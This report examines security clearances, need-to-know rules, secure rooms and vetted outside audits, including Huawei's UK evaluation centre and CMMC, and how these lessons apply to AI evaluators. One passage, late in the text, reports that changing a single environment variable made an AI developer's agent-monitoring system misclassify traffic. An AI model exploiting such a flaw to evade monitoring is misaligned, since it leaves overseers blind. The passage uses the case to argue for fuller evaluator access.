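The exception is the Limited Access Authorization, which the government can grant to a foreign citizen who has a rare skill that a specific contract urgently needs, if no suitable US citizen is readily available. The contracting agency has to agree, and the authorization covers only specified information, no higher than Secret, that the government could release to the person's own country. It cannot cover several categories of information, including communications security and nuclear weapon data. A Canadian expert on detecting sandbagging might qualify for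 one Secret project, but she would need a new case for the next project and could not serve as the company's security officer.

British vetting gives more weight to residence than to nationality. Some posts are open only to British citizens, but no vetting level is restricted to them. Applicants normally need about five years' residence in the UK for a Security Check and about ten for Developed Vetting, though departments can make exceptions.

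A Security Check allows regular, unsupervised access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret. Officials review the applicant's questionnaire, criminal record, credit history and any Security Service (MI5) records, and usually do not interview them. Developed Vetting allows regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret. It adds a detailed review of the person's finances, a long interview about their private life and inquiries with people who know them. The two levels correspond roughly to US Secret and Top Secret clearances. For an evaluation team, the main difference is the treatment of foreign nationals. A French researcher who has lived in London for ten years has a realistic chance of getting a British clearance, whereas the same researcher in San Francisco would need US citizenship or a rare exception to get an American one.

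### Time, cost and refusals

Official figures for processing times differ so much because they cover different people and leave out different cases:

| Cases | Secret | Top Secret | Cases in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, reported September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | All |
| Contractors, October–December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days | Fastest 90% |
| Whole government, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Fastest 90% |
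| Government target | 40 days | 75 days | |

An outside verifier should plan on the first row. DCSA presented those figures to NISPPAC, and ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site, reported them. The second row, from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, so the difference between the two rows doesn't prove that waits have grown. The Performance Accountability Council's government-wide figures look much better partly because they include so many military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026).

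Adjudication takes 126 of the 243 days needed for a Top Secret clearance, and the investigation takes 97. The gap is wider for a Secret clearance, at 117 days for adjudication and 59 for the investigation. DCSA had worked through its backlog of investigations, which moved the queue to the adjudicators. In March 2026, about 3,000 Tier 5 and 9,000 Tier 3 cases were awaiting adjudication.

The number of pending investigations has since grown again. The council's supplement puts DCSA's inventory at 98,000 cases in January 2026 and over 152,000 in the April–June quarter, but a chart in its main report shows 121,000 for that quarter. Such discrepancies are common. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports that the council changed the Secret figure for one quarter from 104 days to 92 without saying so. The GAO, Congress's audit office, has found the data on timeliness and reciprocity too unreliable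 for proper oversight. The data are good enough to show that a contractor's clearance takes six to eight months on average, but not that the wait has changed by a few weeks.

The investigation is the cheap part of getting a clearance. *NISPOM in 2026* (2026), another article for cleared employers, lists prices for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 as $735 for Tier 3 and $6,240 for Tier 5, both up 10%. The Department of War pays these bills for its contractors, but the company pays for its security officer, its lawyers and the months when a specialist can't do the job they were hired for.

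Refusals are rare. The director of the hearings office told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure leaves out people who never apply because they expect to fail, and those whose employers drop them while they wait. It also includes reinvestigations of people who had already passed, so the refusal rate for newcomers may be higher than 2%.

DCSA had about 984,000 contractor employees enrolled in continuous vetting in September 2026. They made up roughly a quarter of everyone in the program, which implies a total of nearly four million people. Enrollment is the best recent guide to how many people hold clearances, though some of those enrolled have left their jobs.

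### A twelve-person evaluator, from sponsorship to first access

A US evaluation firm has 12 employees and has never held a clearance. A British investor owns 15% of its shares and has the right to name one director, who is a British citizen. In January 2027, an agency wants the firm to verify software at Secret level in the agency's own secure room. The firm has to read a classified annex to negotiate the contract, so the agency can sponsor it before the award. Two managers and four verifiers need clearances.

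| Date | Step | Runs in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | The agency starts work on the DD Form 254 and the sponsorship package | No |
| February 1 | The agency submits the package, and DCSA returns it for correction | No |
| March 1 | DCSA accepts the corrected package | No |
| March 15 | The firm files its governance papers, its SF 328 and a resolution excluding the British director, and the FOCI review begins | Yes, with the clearances |
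| April 14 | The six employees submit their questionnaires and fingerprints | Yes, with the FOCI review |
| October 28 | DCSA grants the six clearances, after 197 days | Yes, with the FOCI review |
| December 20 | The parties complete a security control agreement, 40 weeks after the SF 328 | Last to finish |
| January 10, 2028 | DCSA grants the facility clearance | No |
| January 18 | The verifiers attend a security briefing, sign nondisclosure agreements and open the first file | No |

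The 197 days come from the contractor average, and the 40 weeks come from MITRE. The weeks for preparing and correcting the package and the weeks after the agreement are guesses. The March and April dates fall within DCSA's deadlines of 20 and 45 days after it accepts a sponsorship.

Delays are most common at the start, where DCSA has rejected about half of all sponsorship packages. The longest delay is for the FOCI agreement. A Top Secret contract would not add to the firm's wait, because the six employees' clearances would arrive on December 13, a week before the agreement. Interim clearances for the employees would not normally help, since the firm could not get its own clearance until the FOCI was resolved. The rules do provide for a limited facility clearance when FOCI has not been offset, which might let the firm start sooner.

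The firm's cheapest remedy is to persuade the investor to give up the board seat. A board resolution would then probably be enough, the employees' clearances would be the last step to finish, and work could start in November 2027. If DCSA met its new FOCI targets, the firm would save only the same two months, because its six employees would still be awaiting adjudication.

The delay could have been much longer without the classified annex. A company normally needs its facility clearance before it can submit ordinary employees for clearances. The only exception is for employees who need classified information to bid or negotiate. Without the annex, the four verifiers could not have applied until January 10, 2028, and at the same average pace they would have opened their first file in late July. A lapse in government funding could add to the delay. During the shutdown of late 2025, DCSA's *NISP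 Notification* (2025) told contractors that a government customer would have to name each new applicant and confirm that the applicant was needed for continuing work.

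## Limiting what a verifier sees: need-to-know and the secure room

When the twelve-person firm's verifiers open their first file in January 2028, they may read only that file until someone decides that their task requires more. For ordinary classified material, anyone authorized to hold a document can make that decision, including the engineer who maintains the code or the clerk who keeps the test records. The decision can be made in a minute, without being recorded.

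That is good enough for lending a colleague one report, but a verification team may need several hundred items over a year from people who have never heard of it and who lose nothing by refusing. The program office can avoid many refusals by listing what the team needs before the work starts. The contract's DD Form 254 and statement of work limit what the list can include. The list should name each component, the documents and code that describe it, the systems on which the team needs an account, who holds each item and which verifiers will read it.

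For a satellite's pointing software, the list would include the requirements, the source code, the test logs and the record of known faults. It should also include the interface documents for everything that exchanges data with the pointing software, such as the star tracker, and for any program that runs on the same processor. A program that only shares the processor is easy to forget because it has no role in pointing, but it can delay the pointing software by a few milliseconds. If every holder agrees to the list in advance, the team need only argue about the exceptions.

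### Special access programs

Special access programs are the strict form of need-to-know, in which a designated government official decides who gets in. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) arranges the programs as a tree, with broad "umbrellas" at the top, then compartments, then sub-compartments. Each branch counts as a program in its own right. In an older regulation, the department told its officials to apply need-to-know rigorously to ordinary classified material so that they would need these extra controls only in exceptional cases.

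The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets out how a verifier gets access:

1. Someone who already has access to the program nominates the verifier on a program access request and explains why the task requires it. Nobody can nominate themselves.
2. The verifier fills in a screening questionnaire, or supplies one completed within the past 365 days. The verifier must also be a US citizen, hold a final clearance at the right level and be enrolled in continuous vetting. A contractor's DD Form 254 must cover the program.
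3. Program officials check the stated need and agree or object. If an answer on the questionnaire raises a concern, security staff also consult counterintelligence specialists.
4. The access approval authority, a government employee, approves or refuses the request.
5. The verifier signs an agreement and attends a briefing on what the program protects and how. People in the field call this being "read in".

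If a nominee lacks the clearance, the vetting or the contract paperwork, the nominator can submit a letter of compelling need. The letter has to describe the nominee's unique skills, what the program would gain and why nobody else can do the job. If the program's central office rejects the letter, there is no appeal.

The first step is awkward for an independent verifier, who may need a nomination from the people whose work they are examining. Some programs also cap the number of people with access. Security officers and computer administrators count toward the cap, so a verifier may take a place that the developer wanted for another engineer.

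Once granted access, a verifier has to confirm or redo the questionnaire every year and report private foreign travel at least 30 days ahead. Visiting a foreign embassy in Washington counts as foreign travel. Anyone with access may have to take a polygraph test, and refusing one leads to immediate suspension. Security staff keep a file on each person that contains the access request, the signed agreement, training records, foreign contacts and any security incidents.

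Access ends when the verifier no longer needs it. Someone who is away for more than 180 days, even on parental leave, loses access unless the need continues. A contractor's employee who moves to another organization can keep access only if they support the same contract. In the final debriefing, the verifier returns all program material, identifies every safe they could open and learns what they may put on a résumé. The nondisclosure duty continues for life unless the government releases the person in writing. If the verifier refuses to sign, the security officer gives the debriefing orally in front of a witness and reports the refusal.

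### Tracing a fault beyond the list

Suppose the image-processing code that the satellite engineer wanted belongs to a special access program. To get it, she must find someone inside the program who will nominate her, and together they must explain why tracing a fault in the pointing software requires code she has never seen. Her best evidence will come from what she can already access. For instance, she might show that the pointing software misses its deadline only when the camera is running. If the approving official refuses, he or she must record the reason. The nominator may try again with more justification, but the second request goes to the same office.

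A program that expects such requests could read in one senior verifier at a higher level before the work starts. Under the department's 2024 instruction, access to one branch of the tree normally includes everything below it, so that person could follow a fault across several sub-compartments. This exposes more information than a strict reading of need-to-know would allow, but only to one person.

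The instruction also sets different access rules for two families of programs. For "Joint Force Integration" programs, officials weigh whether a person could help related but separate programs work together, which is close to what a verifier does when tracing a fault. Someone who already has access to a comparable program also has a good claim to access another, provided the need is real. Neither factor applies to "Strategic Enabler" programs, where only the central office or the program manager can approve access.

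Under the 2013 edition of the instruction, which the 2024 edition replaced, Department of Defense employees with assigned audit, investigative or oversight duties counted as having a need-to-know if they met the other conditions for access. The rule did not cover IV&V contractors because they were not employees. A contract could give verifiers a similar need-to-know for components that interact with the software under examination, much as the Air Force lets its nuclear software analysts ask for neighboring code.

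When none of this works, the verifier can write a test and ask the code's owner to run it. This is quick and exposes very little, but the owner is then producing the evidence about its own code. I would trust a result that confirms a fault more than one that clears the code.

AI evaluators face the same problem with fewer established procedures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining evaluators' access by role, so that they get the same access as the developer's own staff doing similar risk assessments. The developer would grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and would tell the evaluator the reason. The developer would therefore have to justify refusing access, whereas need-to-know requires the person asking to justify getting it. This suits work in which nobody can say at the start where the fault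 will be, though a developer that interprets "specific reason" broadly could still refuse many requests.

### Choosing a room

A verifier with permission to read a classified file also needs a secure room to read it in. Most classified work does not require a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) says the most common secure room in the defense world is the open storage area, which contractors long called a closed area. The newer name means that classified material can stay out on desks and shelves after the last person locks up. The room has reinforced walls, a heavy door, a strong lock and an alarm, and people can talk, use computers or manufacture parts in it. It is for classified information that is not subject to the extra rules of compartmented intelligence or special access programs.

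Compartmented intelligence must be handled in a SCIF, and special access material in a special access program facility, which is built to the same standards. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, counts over ten thousand secure areas of all kinds in the private sector.

The cheapest room is usually one the customer already has. The twelve-person firm verifies software at Secret level in its agency's room, so it doesn't have to build anything. To work at its own premises later, it would need government approval to safeguard Secret material there, and probably an open storage area if the team had too much material to lock in a safe. A SCIF would make sense only if the firm expected years of intelligence work.

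### Building a SCIF

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives builders instructions for meeting Intelligence Community Directive 705. The accrediting official, who acts for the agency responsible for the room, must be involved before anyone designs the room, orders materials or signs a contract. Otherwise, the firm may have to tear down walls it has already built.

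| Stage | Who acts | Evidence that it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Accrediting official | Approval of the design concept |
| Construction security plan | Site security manager, with the accrediting official | An approved plan before the award of the building contract |
| Emissions review | Certified specialist | Written results and recommendations |
| Final design | Accrediting official | Approval before building starts |
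| Construction | Site security manager | Regular inspections, with any violation reported within three business days |
| Alarm test | Installer and site security manager | Test results in the accreditation package |
| Accreditation | Accrediting official | Formal approval and an entry in the intelligence agencies' register of SCIFs |

The construction security plan covers the building site, because a builder could hide a microphone in a wall. It sets out who may enter, how guards check identities and search for forbidden items, and who may see the drawings. The specifications recommend US companies and US citizens for the work. Green-card holders may also do it, but the accrediting official must ensure that the site takes extra precautions with any worker who is not a US citizen.

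The suggested standard wall is fairly ordinary, with three layers of five-eighths-inch wallboard, one on the outside and two on the inside. Builders stagger the joints of the inner layers, fill the cavity with sound-absorbing material and seal the edges. The wall has to run from the true floor to the true ceiling, since a gap above a suspended ceiling would let voices out. If classified material will stay out of the safes overnight and the building has no other layer of protection, such as a guarded compound or a controlled lobby, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood to slow an intruder.

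An alarm system guards the room whenever it is empty. The system needs motion sensors, door switches and 24 hours of backup power, and it may not produce more than one false alarm in 30 days. When the alarm goes off, someone with access to the compartmented material must come and inspect the room within 60 minutes or whatever time the accrediting official sets. If the system breaks down, someone with that access must stay in the room until the system works again, or guards must watch the outside. A firm with four cleared verifiers therefore has one of them on call every night of the year.

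Computers and cables give off faint signals that an eavesdropper might use to reconstruct the data. TEMPEST is the government's name for protection against such leaks. Under the specifications, a certified specialist reviews the plans for a SCIF and decides whether the room needs shielding, which may be a layer of foil inside the wall. A room deep inside a large fenced site may need none, because nobody can get close enough to pick up the signals. Fisher goes further and describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

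An agency needs a waiver to exceed the standard as well as to fall short of it. This gives a contractor some defense against an official who asks for thicker walls as a precaution. Manufacturers' claims about ready-made SCIFs may be inaccurate, according to the specifications, so a firm should ask its accrediting official before buying one.

### Working in the room

Visitors to a SCIF hand over their personal electronic devices, and cleared staff escort uncleared visitors at all times. The Department of Defense's manual for special access facilities generally bans unclassified devices that store, record or transmit information, but allows calculators, car key fobs and simple step counters. Medical devices need approval. A verifier could probably wear a glucose sensor but would have to leave the phone that displays its readings outside. Paramedics and firefighters may enter in an emergency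 regardless of clearance, and security staff debrief them as soon as possible afterward.

People with different permissions can work in the same SCIF. The specifications describe three kinds of compartmented area inside it. In the simplest, people read restricted material on approved workstations, with privacy screens if turning the monitor away from colleagues is not enough. The second is a soundproofed office or conference room for discussions. Restricted papers and drives must stay in the third, and everyone who works there must have access to everything it contains. The satellite engineer and the image-processing team could therefore work in the same SCIF without sharing the code.

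Several agencies can share one room. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) quotes the rule that every intelligence agency must accept a SCIF accredited by any other. A verifier should first ask whether the room has a waiver, because for special access facilities the department requires a new user to accept the existing accreditation only if there is none. The host and the new user must also sign a co-use agreement before the new user moves in. An agreement between a contractor and the government lapses when either side's contract period ends, so a verifier with three customers may have three agreements with different end dates.

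Inspectors return to special access facilities at least every three years and may arrive unannounced. ODNI lets SCIFs accredited before the 2010 directive continue under the standards of their last accreditation, but they must normally meet the current standards when they are next due for re-accreditation. ODNI's *ICS 705-2* requires agencies to report each re-accreditation to the central register within 30 days.

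### What a SCIF costs and how long it takes

Fisher says a compliant room costs several times as much as ordinary office space. He gives no dollar figure, and one would be of limited use because the cost depends on the building, the shielding and whether material stays out overnight. A firm should get a quotation after the accrediting official has approved the concept, and treat any earlier figure as a guess.

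Planning, construction and accreditation usually take 12 to 24 months or longer, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*. The property consultancy earns money when contractors start such projects early, but its estimate is plausible given the number of approvals. If the twelve-person firm waited for its facility clearance in January 2028 before starting, it would have a SCIF between January 2029 and January 2030, or later. It could start building sooner, but it might then pay for a room that no agency accredits.

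The standards are also changing. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence told all SCIFs and special access facilities in the United States to meet the directive's requirements by the end of 2028. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) called that year's changes the largest in 15 years, with new attention to radio and electromagnetic threats, and expected them to affect landlords as well as contractors. Fisher still gave the 2028 deadline in July 2026, but by then a May 4 memo had withdrawn the requirement for upgrade plans, and Cushman & Wakefield reports that no uniform deadline remains. The 2021 specifications stay in force until a revision appears. Anyone signing a ten-year SCIF lease now should settle in it who pays for the next upgrade.

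### The source-code room in patent cases

American courts deal with a similar problem in cases that involve no government secrets. In a patent suit over software, one company often has to show its source code to experts working for another, which may be a competitor. The Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a model that companies in that court can use as written or modify. Its section on source code is optional.

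The side that hired the expert first sends the code's owner the expert's résumé and a list of the expert's current employers, sources of professional income over the past five years and recent court testimony. Past and current employees of either company or its competitors do not qualify. The owner has 14 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, the hiring side can go to the judge, and the owner has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for disclosure. This procedure is usually much faster than a clearance, but it screens for conflicts of interest and would probably miss a foreign agent with a clean résumé.

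The expert reads the code in a secured room, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers. The computer is not connected to the internet or other machines, and the expert may not copy anything from it. The owner may watch, but only to make sure that nobody records or copies the code. The expert's side keeps a record of everyone who inspects the code, and the model suggests a paper log with dates and times where the case justifies one.

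The expert may ask for printouts of limited portions of the code that are reasonably necessary for court papers, expert reports or testimony, but may not print code to read at home. The printouts stay in a locked area, and nobody may scan or photograph them. If the owner thinks a request is too large, the expert's side has to justify it.

The model order also includes an optional clause that bars anyone who has seen the code from helping to write or amend patents in the same field for two years after the case ends. A secure room cannot stop people from remembering ideas from the code, but this clause makes one profitable use of those ideas harder.

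Companies often ask for stricter terms, and judges do not always agree. K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014) reports that Apple wanted to treat any printout of more than 30 pages as presumptively excessive and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. The court called these limits arbitrary. Apple had more success in an earlier case. According to K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court banned phones from the room, where Apple promised to provide a landline, and made the reviewers take their notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied.

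A judge can settle such disputes as they arise, but an outside verifier working under a private contract has no judge. The contract should therefore name someone who can quickly decide whether the verifier gets another printout or file.

### Signs that the controls are blocking the work

Secure rooms make some kinds of verification difficult. Verifiers usually want to run their own analysis tools, but in a special access facility security officials must approve any laptop or test instrument before it is brought in. Many commercial tools also check their license over the internet and will not start on an isolated machine. The patent court's model order provides for code in a searchable form, but does not entitle experts to install tools or run the program. An analyst following the Air Force's rules for nuclear software, which call for rebuilding the program from source, would need further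 permission to do so under that order.

A reviewer can detect this problem by comparing the verification plan with the report. If the plan called for automated analysis but the report describes people reading code, the team probably never got its tools into the room. The team should submit its equipment list when it requests the room, and try every tool on a disconnected computer beforehand.

Notes on classified code are generally classified too, so they have to stay in an approved room or safe. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* summarizes a 2012 article on overprotective court orders, in which Loren and Johnson-Laird discussed orders that allowed only handwritten notes and restricted the study of code outside the room. A verifier who writes the report elsewhere has to work from memory, so the findings tend to lack file names or line numbers. A useful test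 is to ask the verifier, a month later, for the exact steps that reproduce a fault. If answering requires another visit, the program should provide a place to write inside the room.

Shared rooms may be full. A team may discuss a special access program in someone else's SCIF only if the SCIF's security officer agrees and the meeting does not disturb the work there. The department also allows temporary special access working areas, but people may use them for no more than 40 hours a month, the accreditation lasts at most 12 months, and nobody may store program material in them. These limits allow at most 480 hours in total, or twelve 40-hour weeks, so a verification job that needs 600 hours in the room cannot finish there. Someone who compares the hours in the access log with the hours planned each month will see the problem early.

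The most serious failure is a list that leaves out the faulty component, because the verifiers may never find out. Charnock and colleagues describe an example from METR's assessment of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from the system they run on, caused the monitoring system to misclassify agent traffic and made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator given only a list of documents about the monitor might well have missed it.

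A program can look for this failure in its record of access requests. A team that traces faults properly will sometimes need things that nobody listed. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI, they asked for a fuller set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first set. If a team works on a complex system for a year and never asks for anything outside its list, it is more likely to have learned that asking is useless than to have had a perfect list. The program manager should ask the team's members which other files they would have opened.

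## Two tests of vetted outside assessment: Huawei's UK centre and US defense cybersecurity audits

Defense programs publish little about how vetting affects the teams that check their software. Two schemes for examining private companies have produced better data. In Britain, people with a high-level clearance have inspected the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. In the United States, auditors who have passed lighter vetting inspect the computer systems of defense contractors.

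### The centre in Banbury

Huawei became a prominent supplier to British telephone networks after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. The government wanted assurance that the equipment did not threaten national security, and in 2010 Huawei agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sponsored the staff's clearances and directed their security work, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

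The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, responded to a parliamentary committee that doubted the centre's independence. Huawei employed the staff who inspected its products, and the committee wanted GCHQ to employ them instead. The government left them at Huawei and in early 2014 set up an Oversight Board, chaired by GCHQ's head of cyber security. A Huawei executive is the deputy chair, and officials and network operators have seats.

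The adviser had concluded that the centre was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. The news site Verdict quoted a simpler explanation, that the arrangement protected Huawei's intellectual property. The code stayed in a Huawei building with Huawei employees, so owning the centre probably did more than the clearances to ease the company's fear of leaks. The clearances mainly reassured the British government. They may have worried Huawei, since they came from an intelligence agency where the centre's managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years.

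### Staff numbers and the wait for clearance

Everyone at the centre needs Developed Vetting, the British counterpart of a Top Secret clearance. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) states that staff also had to be UK nationals. This rule, which is stricter than British vetting in general, would have barred the French researcher in London from working in Banbury.

The centre had 21 staff in 2013 and 25 in 2014, with four posts vacant. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), it had 30 staff, and Huawei had provided the budget for 37. At the end of 2020 it had 39 staff and a budget for 40, plus two extra posts for flexibility.

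The centre had to interview many candidates to grow. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications, held 115 telephone interviews, met 29 candidates in person and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew just before starting. Recruitment agencies also put forward 67 people who did not meet the up-front requirements for Developed Vetting. The board thought they would almost certainly have failed the lower-level Security Check too, so few of them would have qualified under a less demanding clearance.

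New staff typically waited six months for their clearance. Until it came, cleared colleagues escorted them and reviewed all their work, and they could not contribute directly to the evaluation reports. The auditors found four uncleared people in November 2014, about one in six of the staff. For 2020 they found three among 39 staff, and one of the three had waited more than a year because of the pandemic.

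Some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. In the year covered by the 2015 report, two people on probation left because they had not cooperated properly with vetting, and one of them was dismissed. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records no failures in Developed Vetting during 2020.

GCHQ had assigned two vetting officers to work mainly on the centre's cases, which may have spared the centre worse delays. The government's vetting service aimed to finish 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days but managed 7% in April 2022, according to UKAuthority's report on a National Audit Office study. One reason was that the service had trouble recruiting for digital roles, so a shortage of technical skill can slow vetting as well as the search for candidates.

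### What the inspectors found

In 2014, the team completed five evaluations of single products and four of whole network deployments. In 2020, with over 50% more staff, it produced 24 product evaluations, five network evaluations and a report on software quality, despite losing time to the pandemic. Sensitive work could only happen inside the secure building, so during lockdowns the staff built tools and did research instead.

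Some of the faults were serious. Three that the team found in 2015 required changes to equipment already running in British networks. In 2019 it found critical vulnerabilities in the code that fixed-access products exposed to users, and blamed them on particularly poor programming. Huawei rewrote some of that code, and the team examined it again. Another problem was an old operating system whose mainstream support ended in 2020. By the end of that year, a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed attention.

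The board's confidence fell as these findings accumulated. In 2015 it was satisfied that the centre had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. By 2018 it could offer "only limited assurance", according to ITPro's *UK gov*. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, quotes the board's 2019 finding of "serious and systematic defects" in the company's engineering. The board did not attribute these defects to interference by the Chinese state. The report for 2020 found no overall improvement in product quality. The board's confidence probably fell partly because the team had become better at finding subtle faults.

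The NCSC also had some doubt about whether the inspectors were reading the right code and, like the US Air Force with its nuclear software, wanted proof that they were. It required what it calls binary equivalence, a clear link between the source code in Banbury and the products in British networks, with any differences easily explained. During 2020, the tenth year of the centre's work, Huawei met this standard for eight product builds. It promised to do so for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from that December. Where the link was missing, even an inspector with a clearance could read every line in Banbury and still not know what was running in a telephone exchange.

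The NCSC called the centre's expertise world class, but it also directed the work and had a stake in the centre's reputation. The faults the centre found are better evidence that a small, heavily vetted team can do demanding technical work. No unvetted team read the same code, so the effect of vetting on the quality of the work is unknown.

### Auditing independence from the paymaster

Each year the Oversight Board commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for the audit, and the auditors themselves held Developed Vetting clearance. They examined budgets, hiring, procurement, the choice of evaluations, Huawei's cooperation and report writing.

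The first audit found that managers at Huawei UK had been setting the inspectors' annual bonuses, and that the centre's own managers learned the amounts only after Huawei had issued them. The board rated the risk as low and had the centre's managers review future bonuses. An AI evaluator paid by a developer should expect this sort of problem, and a background check would not reveal it.

The audit for 2020 was favorable overall, with four exceptions. One concerned the uncleared staff, and another the monthly planning updates, which had stopped during the pandemic and not fully resumed. The other two involved Huawei more directly. The letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money and staff had expired on December 20, and Huawei was late in issuing a new one. Huawei also delivered hardware late, missing the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces the centre had requested.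 The auditors had reported similar delays in previous years. The board accepted that the work had not suffered, but a company could use slow delivery to hinder an inspection and plausibly deny doing so.

The independent auditors did not assess the inspectors' technical competence, physical access to the building or access to its computers. They also took the budget agreed with Huawei as given, so they checked whether the managing director controlled it but not whether it was large enough. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, reviewed technical competence, so nobody outside the arrangement judged the quality of the inspections.

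A more serious dispute concerned which products the centre examined. The board considered it vital that the NCSC alone decide this, but in 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice in practice. The board objected and recorded that Huawei understood its position.

Still, the best evidence of the centre's independence is that its findings repeatedly embarrassed Huawei, its owner. The board, including Huawei's executives, unanimously agreed to the report that found no overall improvement in the company's products. GCHQ had the power to settle disagreements on the board, and Huawei would have struggled to keep selling to British operators without the centre. These two conditions probably explain much of the centre's freedom, and an evaluator hired by a developer under a private contract has neither advantage.

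### After the sanctions

US trade sanctions disrupted the centre before Britain reduced the centre's workload. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei UK, including the centre, on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology. To keep the centre operating, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to transfer it on November 1, 2020 to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. Huawei remained its indirect parent.

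By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC feared that sanctions would prevent it from properly assessing some new products. In July 2020 it advised operators to stop buying them, so it expected the centre to receive far fewer new products. Equipment already in the networks still needed inspection, and Huawei confirmed that the centre would continue on the existing model in 2021. It is unclear what happened to the centre after that.

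### Vetting the auditors of defense contractors

The American scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), covers far more companies, but its inspections are much shallower. Its auditors check whether a contractor protects sensitive government files on its network, and have no reason to study the contractor's products in depth.

The Department of War created the scheme because many contractors had not implemented the security measures in their contracts, though they often reported that they had. *CMMC is (Not) Cancelled* (Camejo, 2026) lists several legal settlements. Government assessors gave one company, LOGZONE, a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 over allegations that included a false score based on a fictitious computer environment. These cases are a fair argument for outside checks, although Camejo's firm sells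 help with such checks.

At Level 1, contractors that hold only ordinary contract information assess themselves against 15 basic safeguards. At Level 2, contractors that hold controlled unclassified information must meet 110 requirements. Under the plan, authorized outside firms would certify most Level 2 contractors.

The rule, 32 CFR Part 170, requires vetting of both the assessors and the firms that employ them. Each assessor undergoes a Tier 3 background investigation, as for a Secret clearance, but does not receive a clearance. People who are not eligible for that investigation can pass an equivalent that the Department of Defense (DoD) accepts, so foreign nationality is less of an obstacle than in classified work. Each firm undergoes a review of its foreign ownership, and government assessors check its network. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, a firm must meet 12 requirements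 before it can conduct assessments.

Assessors also need professional experience in cybersecurity and auditing. To limit conflicts of interest, the rule bars them from assessing a company they helped prepare for assessment within the previous three years. The audited company still chooses and pays its auditor, much as Huawei paid for Banbury, but here the auditor also risks losing the customer to a more lenient competitor.

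Certification was due to become a condition of many contracts on November 10, 2026. On July 13, the department suspended that phase and gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Contractors must still assess themselves, and government teams can check them. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that by September the department had received over 1,100 responses, more than half of which favored the pause. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. The November date passed without the general requirement for outside audits, which the industry had spent years preparing for.

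### How many auditors for how many companies

Most of the capacity figures come from companies that sell CMMC services and benefit when contractors feel rushed. Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* puts the number of authorized firms at about 97 and the number of companies needing Level 2 certification at more than 80,000, or over 800 companies for each firm.

Individual assessors are harder to count. LowerPlane's *CMMC 2.0* (2026) reports that there are fewer than 600 and that 2,000 to 3,000 are needed. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, quotes experts who wanted thousands of assessors instead of "around 100", but that figure is close to the number of firms, so comparing it with a target for individual assessors would make the shortage look several times worse than it is. LowerPlane also reports that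 only about 1,042 contractors, or 1.4% of those registered, held a Level 2 or Level 3 certificate in early 2026.

Waiting times varied between firms. Redspin, one of the first firms authorized, told ExecutiveGov that its next opening was around November but that earlier dates often came up, and it disputed claims of long waits. Since Host's article appeared in May, November probably meant a wait of about six months. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* advertised that the company had bookings well into 2027. Both accounts either predate the suspension or cannot be dated with confidence, so they are weak evidence of the wait in December 2026, when many contractors no longer had a deadline.

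Camejo wrote that assessment firms could charge whatever they liked. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm as much as $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). That figure is the top of a range and probably includes the work of becoming compliant as well as the auditor's fee, so it is a poor estimate of the price of an audit.

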